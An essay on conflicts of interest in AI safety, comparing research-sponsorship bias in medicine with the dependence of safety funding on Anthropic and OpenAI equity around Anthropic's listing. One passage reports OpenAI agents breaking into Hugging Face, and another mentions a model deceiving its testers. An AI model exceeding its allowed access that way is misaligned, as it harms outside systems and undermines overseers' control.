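The second experiment paid people to be objective. It put 112 volunteers into groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of a company and an agent to advise each of them. After giving their advice, the agents wrote a valuation that only the experimenters would see. They earned a $3 bonus if it came within $3 million of the $14 million estimated by a panel of eight professors of accounting and finance. The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. By then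 the agents had nothing to gain from favouring their clients and could lose the bonus, so they presumably believed what they wrote.

The agents also had little idea how biased they were. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by an average of $130,000, but the valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. In a third experiment with the same company, 57% of agents bet they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were.

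Some agents in the second experiment received a flat $9, some earned more when their client got a better price, and some hoped that the client would reward them with further business. The method of payment had no detectable effect on their private valuations. That result doesn't rule out an effect of money, because the 56 agents, about nine for each combination of side and payment, were too few to detect anything but a large difference, and the sums were only a few dollars. The experiment does show that people on a fixed fee still lean towards the side they work for, but it can't be used to estimate how a shareholding of nearly $20 billion affects an Anthropic founder's judgement.

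### Research that companies pay for

The stakes are more realistic in medicine, where companies fund many of the trials of their own drugs. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, pooled 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that those papers covered more than 8,000 trials. The Cochrane review found that company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to conclude that the sponsor's product worked. At that ratio, if 40 of 100 independent trials favoured a drug, about 51 of 100 company-funded trials would.

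Company-funded papers were 1.34 times as likely as other papers to reach favourable overall conclusions, and their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. Some of the bias therefore probably comes from how people describe their findings. Cochrane rates the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. There was too little data to say anything useful about side effects.

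Careful readers would not easily have spotted the problem, because the company-funded trials did as well as the independent trials on most of the standard checks for bias. They did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment.

Other studies also link industry money to favourable findings. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of 206 publications about milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable finding were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer had paid for the research. Of the 16 experimental studies funded by industry alone, none had an unfavourable result, compared with 7 of the other 19. Researchers' personal financial interests seem to matter too. *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes*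 links positive results in drug trials to lead researchers' financial ties. It also cites a 2002 survey of more than 3,000 scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health, in which 15.5% admitted changing a study's design, methods or results under pressure from a funder.

None of these comparisons proves that money changed anyone's findings. A sensible company pays for trials of drugs it expects to work, so its trials would come out better even if everyone involved were objective. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* reports that trials of statins, the cholesterol drugs, tended to favour the sponsor's drug, and raises this as a possible explanation.

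Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, separates the two explanations by looking at trials that compared the same psychiatric drugs but had different funders. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, paid for 14 trials of it against Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, and in one of the three with other funders. Across all the drugs in the data, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer had sponsored the trial. Companies also choose stronger drugs to test and weaker ones to test them against, but this can't explain a difference between trials of the same drugs.

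Most of the difference came from selective publication. Companies' trials were more likely to be published if their drug had done well, and most of the advantage disappeared once Oostrom added the unpublished trials. The advantage was also smaller after 2005, when leading journals began to refuse trials that had not been registered in advance. Even if every published trial were honest and competent, a doctor who read them all would still think too well of the drug. Motivated reasoning is therefore only one way an interest can distort what the public learns, and asking whether individual scientists are sincere will not reveal the others.

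Funders can also steer attention without hiding anything. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study of research projects sponsored by the food industry, in which 40% of the projects dealt with lack of exercise as a cause of ill health and 10% with highly processed food. Even if every project was sound, someone who learned about obesity from them would hear much more about exercise than about what the sponsors sell.

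### Loyalties and good causes

The Cochrane review is little help with the charge against safety advocates, because it uses research without industry sponsors as the standard of comparison. If charities and governments also tilt the research they pay for, the method would not detect it. Oostrom concentrates on financial interests because it is easy to say which drug a manufacturer wants to win, and much harder to say what a university or a government wants. There is far more evidence about corporate money than about other interests, partly because corporate money is easier to study.

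There is good evidence that people favour their own side even when they aren't paid more for it. Babcock and colleagues describe a 1954 study in which Princeton and Dartmouth students watched a rough football game between their universities and counted the fouls. Each team's supporters counted fewer fouls by that team than the opposing supporters did. *More Than a Feelin'*, an article on legal settlements, reports a similar bias among expert witnesses. Psychologists who believe the prosecution has hired them rate the same defendant as more dangerous than those who believe they are working for the defence. Their position is uncomfortably close to that of an AI safety researcher, who also judges how dangerous something is, often for an employer with a known view.

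Belief in a cause could have a similar effect. White hat bias is the distortion of research findings to serve what people believe is a good end. Mark Cope and David Allison named it in a 2010 paper on obesity research. They examined how later papers described two studies of sweetened drinks and body weight, and found that most overstated the studies' evidence against the drinks. *The impact of investigator bias in nutrition research* adds artificial sweeteners and breastfeeding to the affected topics, and suggests that the current debate over ultra-processed food may be another. In AI, the equivalent would be a campaigner who reports that a model deceived its testers but omits that the testers had designed the situation to encourage deception.

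Cope and Allison disclosed that they had taken money from food and drink companies, so their complaint about public health researchers has the same weakness as an AI investor's complaint about "doomers". But anyone can check whether the papers they criticised described results accurately, which is a better test than guessing at either party's motives. Their evidence is narrower than Cochrane's. It comes from a few topics in one field and concerns how researchers described other people's results, so it doesn't show how often a charity's money changes the results themselves.

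Bero and Grundy disagree with Wiersma and colleagues over whether non-financial interests count as conflicts, and these findings bear on that dispute. A job at an organisation that exists to reduce AI risk was hard to classify using Bero and Grundy's tests. The experiments make such a job look more like a conflict, because people leaned towards the side they worked for even when their pay did not depend on it. Bero and Grundy are probably right that rules written for shareholdings will not work for private convictions. But readers deciding how much to trust a claim have reason to worry about convictions as well as jobs.

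Bero's own work shows how hard it is to separate a non-financial interest from expertise. She co-wrote the Cochrane review, which pooled some studies that she and her co-authors had written. Under the broad definition, they had a non-financial interest in finding that sponsorship matters, but under hers they were experts in their subject.

### Company money in AI research

Research on AI funding has so far documented who takes company money better than it has documented the money's effects. The best-known early example is *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), in which Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They examined computer science professors at four leading North American universities, and more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from a large technology company. They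 argued that such funding can improve a company's image, influence the questions scientists ask and help the company find sympathetic academics.

The tobacco comparison shows that the companies use similar methods, but not that they get similar results. A professor with a Google grant might have reached the same conclusions without it, and Google may have chosen the professor because of conclusions the professor had already published. The study also predates ChatGPT, and the companies have since become much richer and more important to the field.

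Oostrom's method could help answer this question. AI models are in one respect easier to study than drugs, because a developer, a rival company and an outside evaluator can all run the same test on the same model. If developers regularly reported better safety results for their own models than other testers did, and the gap shrank once unpublished tests were included, that would be good evidence of a sponsorship effect. The same comparison could show whether evaluators whose donors are alarmed about AI report worse results than other testers.

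### Applying the evidence to predictions about AI

The finding that applies best to the AI debate is that people read ambiguous evidence in a way that suits their side, and sincerely believe the result. Babcock and colleagues doubt that experience corrects this bias in negotiators, because they would have to lose in court many times and blame their own judgement each time instead of the judge's. People who make predictions about AI have even less to correct them than the participants in these experiments had. Someone who says that AI will not cause a catastrophe within 20 years may have to wait 20 years to be proved right, and anyone who predicts a catastrophe without giving a date can always say that it is still coming.

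Long-range predictions also depend heavily on what people compare AI with, and interests can affect that choice. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Both sides cited pay in comparable districts, but each tended to consider districts comparable if they helped its case. As Autor notes, this was a survey, not an experiment, and some of the answers may have been tactical. But an investor who compares AI with electricity and a campaigner who compares it with nuclear weapons may be choosing their comparisons in a similar way. Neither comparison is false, and data about today's models won't show which is right.

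Oostrom's finding about unpublished trials applies more to tests of existing models than to predictions. A company that runs ten safety tests and publishes only the seven reassuring ones would mislead the public just as Wyeth's trials could mislead a doctor. A safety group could do the same by publishing only the alarming ones, though it usually has fewer private results to choose from. Predictions about machines that do not exist yet have no test results to withhold, so the distortion is more likely to come from the forecaster's judgement.

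The sizes of these effects do not carry over to the dispute about AI. The figure of 1.27 describes how often drug trials favour their sponsors, so it cannot be used to adjust a builder's estimate of the risk. The laboratory figures come mostly from students who had known of the subject for about an hour and stood to gain a few dollars. Builders and advocates have worked on AI for years, have chosen their side, and have much more to lose. Larger stakes could make the bias worse, while expertise and the fear of public embarrassment could reduce it. The effect of time is also unclear. Spamann found a smaller gap among students who had known their side for five days than among those who had known it for half an hour, but the two groups also had different reading to do.

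The experiments, unlike the AI dispute, also had an outside answer to compare with each side's figures. A judge had set the award, and a panel of professors had valued the company. In the valuation experiment, the two sides' figures averaged $13.7 million, very close to the professors' $14 million. There was some reason to expect the two sides' errors to cancel, because the experimenters had given opposite roles to equal numbers of similar people. Nobody assigned AI builders and safety advocates to their sides that way, so the result is not a good reason to split the difference between them. As Spamann points out, when two randomly chosen groups make different predictions, at least one of them must be biased, but the difference does not show which one, or whether both are.

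## How much of the money for AI safety work depends on the value of AI companies?

Dustin Moskovitz, the largest funder of AI safety nonprofits, made his fortune at Facebook, and for years his grants hardly depended on how well Anthropic or OpenAI did. Future funding may depend much more on Anthropic's share price. Anthropic, its founders and its staff have set aside or promised shares for charity that were worth about $260 billion at the closing price on 23 November 2026, roughly 30 times what Moskovitz's grantmaking organisation has given away since 2014. Nobody has said how much of this will go to AI safety, and the founders, who have promised the most, can still change their minds.

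### The Facebook money

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, keep much of their charitable money in their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, began by deciding where this money should go and now also advises other donors. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, Pollard reports, but AI safety is only one of its causes, alongside global health and animal welfare. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, puts its expected total for this year at $2 billion. About half of that is a single commitment to the global health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends.

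AI safety is a small field, though, so even a modest part of Coefficient's budget matters a great deal. In October 2025 Coefficient conceded that it held "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety and asked other donors to join in. It gave a $36.6 million grant to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that organisations like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy.

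Almost all the money Coefficient has given so far came from the couple's Facebook fortune, according to TNW. A Redwood researcher whose salary came from Facebook shares had little financial reason to care about Anthropic's valuation. But Facebook's parent company, Meta, now builds AI models, so any Meta shares that the couple or their foundation still hold are also a form of lab equity. Their value depends much less on AI than that of Anthropic shares, since most of Meta's income comes from advertising.

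### Does Good Ventures own $7 billion of Anthropic?

Moskovitz was also one of Anthropic's first investors. In the September post that called METR part of Anthropic's payroll, Bass claimed that Good Ventures holds Anthropic shares worth more than $7 billion, up from $500 million early last year, and that these shares now make up most of its portfolio. These are the main factual claims behind the accusation, and public documents support some of them.

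The *New York Times* reported on 19 November that the couple had moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it, and that the stake would now be worth billions of dollars (excerpted in Jacobine 2026, *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). The couple's spokesman, Mike Levine, declined to name the nonprofit, so the article doesn't confirm that it was Good Ventures.

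The available tax returns don't show whether Good Ventures received the shares either. The latest one in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a page from its database of nonprofit filings, covers the year to June 2024, which ended months before the transfer. The foundation had total assets of $7.94 billion at that point. If Good Ventures received a gift of shares in early 2025, it would have to appear in the following year's return.

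Anthropic's prospectus was unlikely to settle the matter. American rules require a company to name the holders of more than 5% of its voting shares, and $7 billion is only about 0.5% of Anthropic at the offering price. A holder that small need not be named unless it sells shares in the offering. The contracts filed with the prospectus do show that some charities own Anthropic stock. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes two agreements that permanently give Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the votes on two charities' shares, though the charities still gain if the shares rise in value.

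Bass's claim that Anthropic shares make up most of the foundation's portfolio is plausible, but it depends on the nonprofit that holds them being Good Ventures and on the foundation's other assets having stayed near their 2024 level. In one place he values the shares at $7.7 billion. Adding that to the foundation's 2024 assets gives $15.6 billion, of which the shares would be 49%. The last private funding round priced Anthropic at about $59 a share, going by figures in Sataua (2026), *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. If Bass used that price, the same shares were worth about $11.5 billion on 23 November, which would raise their portion of the total to 59%.

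His further claim, that METR's funders would fail if Anthropic did, is much weaker. Good Ventures paid out $377 million in the year to June 2024. At that rate, the assets it held before the transfer would last about 21 years even if they earned nothing. They would last only four years if they had to cover $2 billion every year, the total Coefficient expects to give this year, but half of that is a one-off. The couple also evidently have other ways to give, since Good Ventures' tax returns show only about $1.6 billion in charitable payments from 2013 to mid-2024, far less than Coefficient must have directed by then.

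### What a fall in the share price would do

A hypothetical foundation has $8 billion in ordinary investments and $7 billion in shares in AI labs, and pays out 5% of its assets each year. With $15 billion in total, it would give away $750 million a year. If the lab shares halved in value, its assets would fall to $11.5 billion and its grants to $575 million, a cut of 23%. If the shares doubled instead, its grants would rise to $1.1 billion, an increase of 47%.

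The foundation would survive a 23% cut, but some grantees would probably lose all their funding. A foundation that held only lab shares would lose half its budget. The example also assumes that the other $8 billion holds its value. If much of it were in technology companies, a collapse in AI shares would probably reduce its value too, and the cut would be deeper. Real foundations can limit the cut by spending a larger fraction of their assets in bad years. They can also choose which programmes to protect, so they need not cut AI safety in proportion.

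The staff of a safety group might not know any of these figures, only that their main funder is doing well. The figures give some idea of how much the staff would have at stake, but whether that affects what they publish is a separate question.

### Jaan Tallinn's defence of investing

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, has funded AI safety work for years and was another of Anthropic's first investors. His stake has made him a billionaire, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). Much of his giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose grants grew from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. Tallinn has said that the lists of these grants leave out about half of his philanthropy, and that his budget depends on cryptocurrency prices and on how easily he can sell shares in private companies.

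Critics often ask Tallinn why anyone worried about AI would invest in it. He describes his policy roughly as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. In online discussions, he has argued that Anthropic would have found other backers without him, because well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money. He has also argued that he can give more when he is richer, and that the world needs his giving most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares should do best.

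The first of these is plausible but hard to check. Anthropic could surely have raised money from venture capital firms, and Tallinn thinks it might even have got a better price. But he believes its founders didn't want those firms' profit motive to play a large part at the start. He also acknowledges that having investors who cared about safety may have helped with early recruiting, a benefit that another investor's money would not have brought.

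Tallinn's third argument is that the shares are a kind of insurance. TNW takes nearly the opposite view of philanthropy that depends on lab shares, warning that a fall in AI valuations would shrink the budget for checking AI systems just as the need for checks grew. Each view seems right in different circumstances. If AI companies grow rich because their models are becoming powerful, Tallinn will have more to spend when the danger is greatest. If a serious accident frightens investors, he will have less to spend just when people want an investigation. A slump caused by AI proving less capable than people hoped would do less harm, since there would be less to guard against.

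Tallinn accepts that some of the criticism is fair. He hesitated to invest because it might signal approval, but he does not think the world would obviously be better if he had refused. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who also worries about AI, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, mainly to avoid endorsing its plans but also because he feared becoming biased in its favour. Tallinn's arguments don't really answer the concern about bias. They support the view that his investment does good overall, which could be true even if owning the shares made him a worse judge of Anthropic.

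### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

Anthropic's seven founders together hold about 1.69 billion shares and have pledged to give away 80%. Those pledges were worth $112 billion at the offering price, though Canelakes notes that they are not legally binding. In a January essay that also warned about AI's risks, Amodei presented the pledge as an answer to the concentration of wealth. A founder could keep the pledge without giving anything to AI safety.

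Even a founder who kept the pledge in full would be rich because of Anthropic, since a founder's remaining 20% is about 48 million shares, worth around $4 billion at the offering price. The founders would also keep their joint majority of the votes. Sataua notes that a founder can give away 98% of the shares held at the time of the listing and still help decide how the seven cast those votes. A founder who gave that much would have a far smaller financial interest in Anthropic but would be just as responsible for what it does.

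The staff's promises are smaller but probably firmer. About half of the staff take part in a programme in which Anthropic matches the shares they donate with its own, three for one for longer-serving staff and one for one for newer staff. Anthropic filed the programme's terms with its prospectus. When the stock was trading at about $95, TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion and that the company would add about $53 billion. The lockup will delay most of these gifts until next spring.

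Because of the match, the company contributes more than twice as much as its staff. The match also lets individual employees, most of them unknown to the public, direct very large sums. A long-serving engineer who gives $1 million in shares can send $4 million to charity. If even a few dozen such people care about AI safety, they could become important funders of a field that has relied heavily on Coefficient.

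### The company's own fund

In October Anthropic also announced a Public Benefit Fund. It has since given the fund 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, worth about $74 billion at the close on 23 November. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the board may add another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the offering price, so the first addition would come at about $124.50 a share. That 50% rise could more than double the fund's value, from $70 billion at the offering price to roughly $148 billion, because the fund would then hold 7% of the company.

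Anthropic has already transferred the shares, but to a company it wholly owns. It chose this structure over an ordinary American charity so that it could give in different ways, including direct payments to groups of people. It has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. It has given no timetable and has yet to explain in detail who will choose the recipients. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but said it was hard to discuss because it was "all so abstract" (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*).

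Anthropic's example of a use for the fund is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts, which is separate from the severe risks that safety advocates work on. Its other recent pledges are also for other causes: $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million to place people at nonprofits to help them use AI, and $50 million to charities around San Francisco. Treating the whole fund as future income for safety groups would be a mistake.

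Anthropic says that the fund and the earlier pledges by founders and staff together come to roughly 20% of its shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Approval to Put 5% of Shares in Public Benefit Fund* (2026). The stock opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. As it fell from $95 to $87.64, the estimated value of the fund, the staff's pledges and the company's match dropped by $12 billion, which is more than Coefficient has given away in its entire history.

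### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's largest charitable commitment is through the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. The foundation held about a quarter of OpenAI's shares after the company restructured in October 2025. A charity already owns these shares, so no founder has to keep a promise for the money to reach one. TNW reports that the foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year. Its interests include preventing disease and what it calls AI resilience, an area where Coefficient has also made many grants.

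The OpenAI Foundation depends almost entirely on lab equity. If it only held OpenAI shares, it could sell them and invest in something else. But it also has to oversee OpenAI, so its directors decide how cautious the company should be while most of their charitable budget depends on what the company is worth.

The table shows how the main sources compare. It values Anthropic's shares at $87.64, their closing price on 23 November.

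| Source | Amount | How firm is it? | How far does it rest on lab equity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna, through Coefficient | $2 billion in grants this year, for all causes | Good Ventures' assets and the Anthropic stake already belong to nonprofits | Little so far; possibly about half of future assets |
| Jaan Tallinn | $41 million in 2024 through one fund, and more elsewhere | A personal policy | Partly; also on cryptocurrency |
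| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion this year | The foundation already owns the shares | Almost entirely |
| Anthropic's founders | About $118 billion pledged | Voluntary and revocable | Entirely |
| Anthropic's staff | About $21 billion pledged | Mostly locked up until spring | Entirely |
| Anthropic's match of staff gifts | About $49 billion | Under a plan filed with the prospectus | Entirely |
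| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | About $74 billion | Shares transferred, but Anthropic owns the fund | Entirely |

### Ransohoff's $370 billion

Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, made the best-known estimate of how much this could add up to in May. She put the combined charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees at about $370 billion, and assumed the donors would spend 10% of that a year, or $37 billion. Berger rounds this to about $40 billion and compares it to four or five Gates Foundations. It would still be small compared with the $617 billion Americans gave to charity in 2025.

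The $370 billion is what donors would have if they kept their promises and the companies kept their value, and it would shrink if valuations fell. Ransohoff published her essay when both companies were private, and her figure depended on both going public as planned. Anthropic's valuation has risen since, and the company has added the Public Benefit Fund, which her three categories do not include, so her estimate of the assets now looks low. She also wrote that annual giving could approach $100 billion in a more optimistic case, with valuations doubling and donors spending faster. Doubling the assets alone would raise annual giving to only $74 billion, so donors would also have to spend 13% or 14% of the assets each year.

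Her assumption about spending seems more doubtful. American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year, half the rate she assumed, and donor-advised funds have no minimum. At 5%, the $37 billion becomes $18.5 billion. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects the new AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones. Many of them believe the next few years will decide how AI turns out, which is a good reason to give early.

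Ransohoff's projection covers all kinds of philanthropy, but even a small share of the money would transform AI safety. If donors spent $37 billion a year and gave 5% of it to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.9 billion a year, nearly as much as Coefficient expects to give to all its causes in 2026. Nearly all of that money would come from people and institutions with shares in two of the companies that safety groups are supposed to watch.

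### Family and friends

The personal connections between funders and companies are much older than Anthropic's listing. Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), the field's main funder. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, who runs the company with her brother. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic too, where he led the latest revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models.

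Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published in March, lists many other ties. Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei and Jack Clark and Anthropic researcher Amanda Askell have all promised at least 10% of their income to charities through Giving What We Can, an organisation from the effective altruism movement. Askell was once married to Will MacAskill, who co-founded the organisation. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. But they are a small part of Anthropic's staff, which had reached 5,300 by November, and the Amodeis have distanced themselves from the movement. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient, so it may not be impartial about these ties,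 but readers can check most of the facts it lists.

Money and friendship are hard to separate in AI safety. Jared Kaplan, another Anthropic founder, recalls that he and Dario Amodei got to know each other as doctoral students, when they shared a car to an event and talked about which charities did the most good. People who met through an interest in charity and AI risk went on to found companies, foundations and research groups, and they now fund and hire one another. Berger says Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and it also has links to OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation hired his colleague Jacob Trefethen to lead its work on disease.

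The revised policy recommends that companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and it requires that those reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Karnofsky wrote that many Anthropic employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A nonprofit could therefore own no Anthropic shares while its largest donors own them.

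A donor's investments do not always show what the donor wants. Moskovitz attended Anthropic's board meetings as a non-voting observer, and a nonprofit he chose holds shares that gain value as the company grows. Yet he told the *Times* that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. A slowdown would probably reduce the value of those shares.

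### Who turns the money down

Some groups refuse donations from AI companies and their employees. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and that in practice it has usually been stricter. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, accepts no gifts from frontier AI developers or their employees. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, takes money from large labs. As of March, the nonprofits Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on donations from lab employees.

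These refusals deal more thoroughly with where donors work than with what they invest in. Tarbell turns away a $1,000 gift from an Anthropic engineer, but its publication, Transformer, depends mainly on Coefficient, whose founders' Anthropic stake is now held by a nonprofit they will not name. If that nonprofit sells some of the shares and gives the proceeds to Coefficient, the funding for Transformer's reporters will depend partly on Anthropic's share price, even though no donor or grantee will have broken a rule.

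## Does that money make safety groups more alarmed or less critical of their donors?

Safety advocates were warning about AI long before Anthropic existed, so lab-linked funding did not create their alarm. Nor has it silenced all criticism of Anthropic, whose shares some donors hold. Several safety groups now attack the company in public. The funding may still make some groups more careful about what they say, though the evidence for that is thin. Donors can also change what people in a field say overall, without changing anyone's mind, by giving most to the groups they already agree with.

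### What each theory predicts

According to the theory that money buys alarm, donors who hold Anthropic shares profit from paying for warnings about AI because the warnings serve as advertising or help bring about regulatory capture. Bass gave the fullest version in September 2026. Three days later, Crozier (2026) made a similar charge in the *Washington Examiner* article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. If the theory is right, groups that depend on these donors should describe AI as immensely powerful and recommend rules that Anthropic can easily meet. They should almost never ask a government to halt Anthropic's work or break up the company, because that would destroy the value of the shares.

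If the money makes the same groups less critical of their donors, they can still say what they like about AI in general, but they would be gentler with Anthropic than with OpenAI or Google when the companies do similar things. Their policy proposals might also suit Anthropic. No donor has to ask for any of this. A director may cut a paragraph from a report because they imagine a donor would object, even if the donor would have welcomed it.

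If the money has no effect, safety advocates should criticise Anthropic more when it does something they dislike, and should criticise other companies just as much for the same behaviour. Knowing who funds a group would then not help predict what it says about Anthropic.

Only groups that receive the money, or hope to, can provide evidence for or against these predictions. A campaign that takes nothing from Anthropic's investors may call for the company's closure, but that doesn't show how their money affects safety groups.

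### Which came first, the worry or the shares?

The order of events counts against the theory that donors' money makes safety groups more alarmed. As Transformer points out, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was funding AI safety work before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on its AI policy grants, writes in *lukeprog's quick takes* that he has been pessimistic since 2010, about a decade before Anthropic was founded. His personal view since then has been that building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under anything like current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone, though he is less sure when he takes other people's opinions into account. Moskovitz and Tallinn were also worried about AI, and that seems to be part of why they invested in Anthropic.

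Bass could accept all of this, because much of his argument is about the volume of warnings. He writes that as Anthropic grows, there is "simply more money" for spreading the message. That will probably be true once Anthropic's staff and founders start giving, since any cause spreads its message more widely when its donors get richer. It has been less true so far, because nearly all of Coefficient's grants have come from Facebook shares. More warnings are also not necessarily less accurate, and for the theory to work, the warnings have to help Anthropic too.

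### The MisAnthropic statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a short text that says "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Its signers object that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while racing to achieve it first. They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges. They also accuse it of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", which resembles the capture charge that Sacks and others had made. Some of the signers are people whom critics call instruments of Anthropic's regulatory strategy.

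The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. Its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says CAIS joined the coalition, whereas its newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), says CAIS led it. When the newsletter came out, six days after the statement was published, the statement had more than 1,000 signatures.

*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the grounds for CAIS's criticism of Anthropic. Anthropic had presented recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, and in February it had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. CAIS also says that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

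The signers include the heads of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI, which all campaign about or research severe risks from AI. Tyler Johnston, who studied the backlash against safety groups, also signed. So did some people who usually oppose these groups, such as Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. A few signers run technology companies, including Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now heads River AI. A coalition this broad is unlikely to share one financial motive, but some of its members might profit if Anthropic did badly.

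CAIS is the most useful case because it has taken money from the donors in question. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article on the field's finances, reports that nearly half of its operating revenue in 2022 and 2023 came from Open Philanthropy. The timing of CAIS's attack also put money at risk. In September, Stan (2026) had explained in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* how much future philanthropy depended on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. An organisation that protected its donors' shares would hardly have published this statement just before the listing.

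The statement attacks the reputation for safety that, according to its signers, helps Anthropic raise money. A critic could still call it advertising, since it treats Anthropic as a company that might really build superintelligence. But if this statement doesn't count against the hype theory, it is hard to think of anything CAIS could have published about Anthropic that would.

The statement is good evidence that lab-linked funding has not silenced the whole field, but weaker evidence about the groups that rely on that funding most. The figures on CAIS's revenue are about three years old, and an organisation that no longer receives or expects a donor's money has less to lose by offending that donor. PauseAI US, whose founder also signed, says it has never depended on Open Philanthropy.

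The statement's website shows only some of the signatures, and none of the signers it names is listed as working for METR, Redwood Research, Epoch AI or FAR AI. Redwood depends heavily on Coefficient, which fits the view that funding buys silence. But METR refuses money from AI companies, and it has an obvious reason not to sign, since an evaluator that joins a campaign against a company can't easily present itself as a neutral judge of that company's models. Others may have thought the statement unfair.

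Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of CAIS, has claimed that some groups privately agreed with the statement but feared for their relationships or funding. If true, this is the most direct evidence that money keeps safety groups quiet. But he named none of the groups, so nobody can check the claim with them. He also has a reason to think his campaign had more support than the signatures show, and people who turn down a request often give the reason least likely to offend. Even if every group was frank with him, fear of losing relationships is separate from fear of losing funding. A group afraid of losing its access to Claude would keep quiet even if its donors had no investments in AI companies.

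### Has criticism followed conduct?

Until last autumn, critics did go easier on Anthropic. When Jacob Coxon resigned in September, Fortune observed that Anthropic had largely avoided public rebukes from departing researchers, most of which had been about OpenAI. We'd expect this if money bought silence, but also if OpenAI had behaved worse, and OpenAI had recently lobbied against SB 53 and subpoenaed its critics.

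Criticism of Anthropic increased as it approached the largest stock market listing in history, when its friends had more to lose than ever. This fits badly with the theory that money keeps safety groups silent. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that prominent people in AI safety broke openly with the company in the months before the listing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who now helps set safety standards for AI companies, told her that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic replied that it remained true to its aim of showing that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially.

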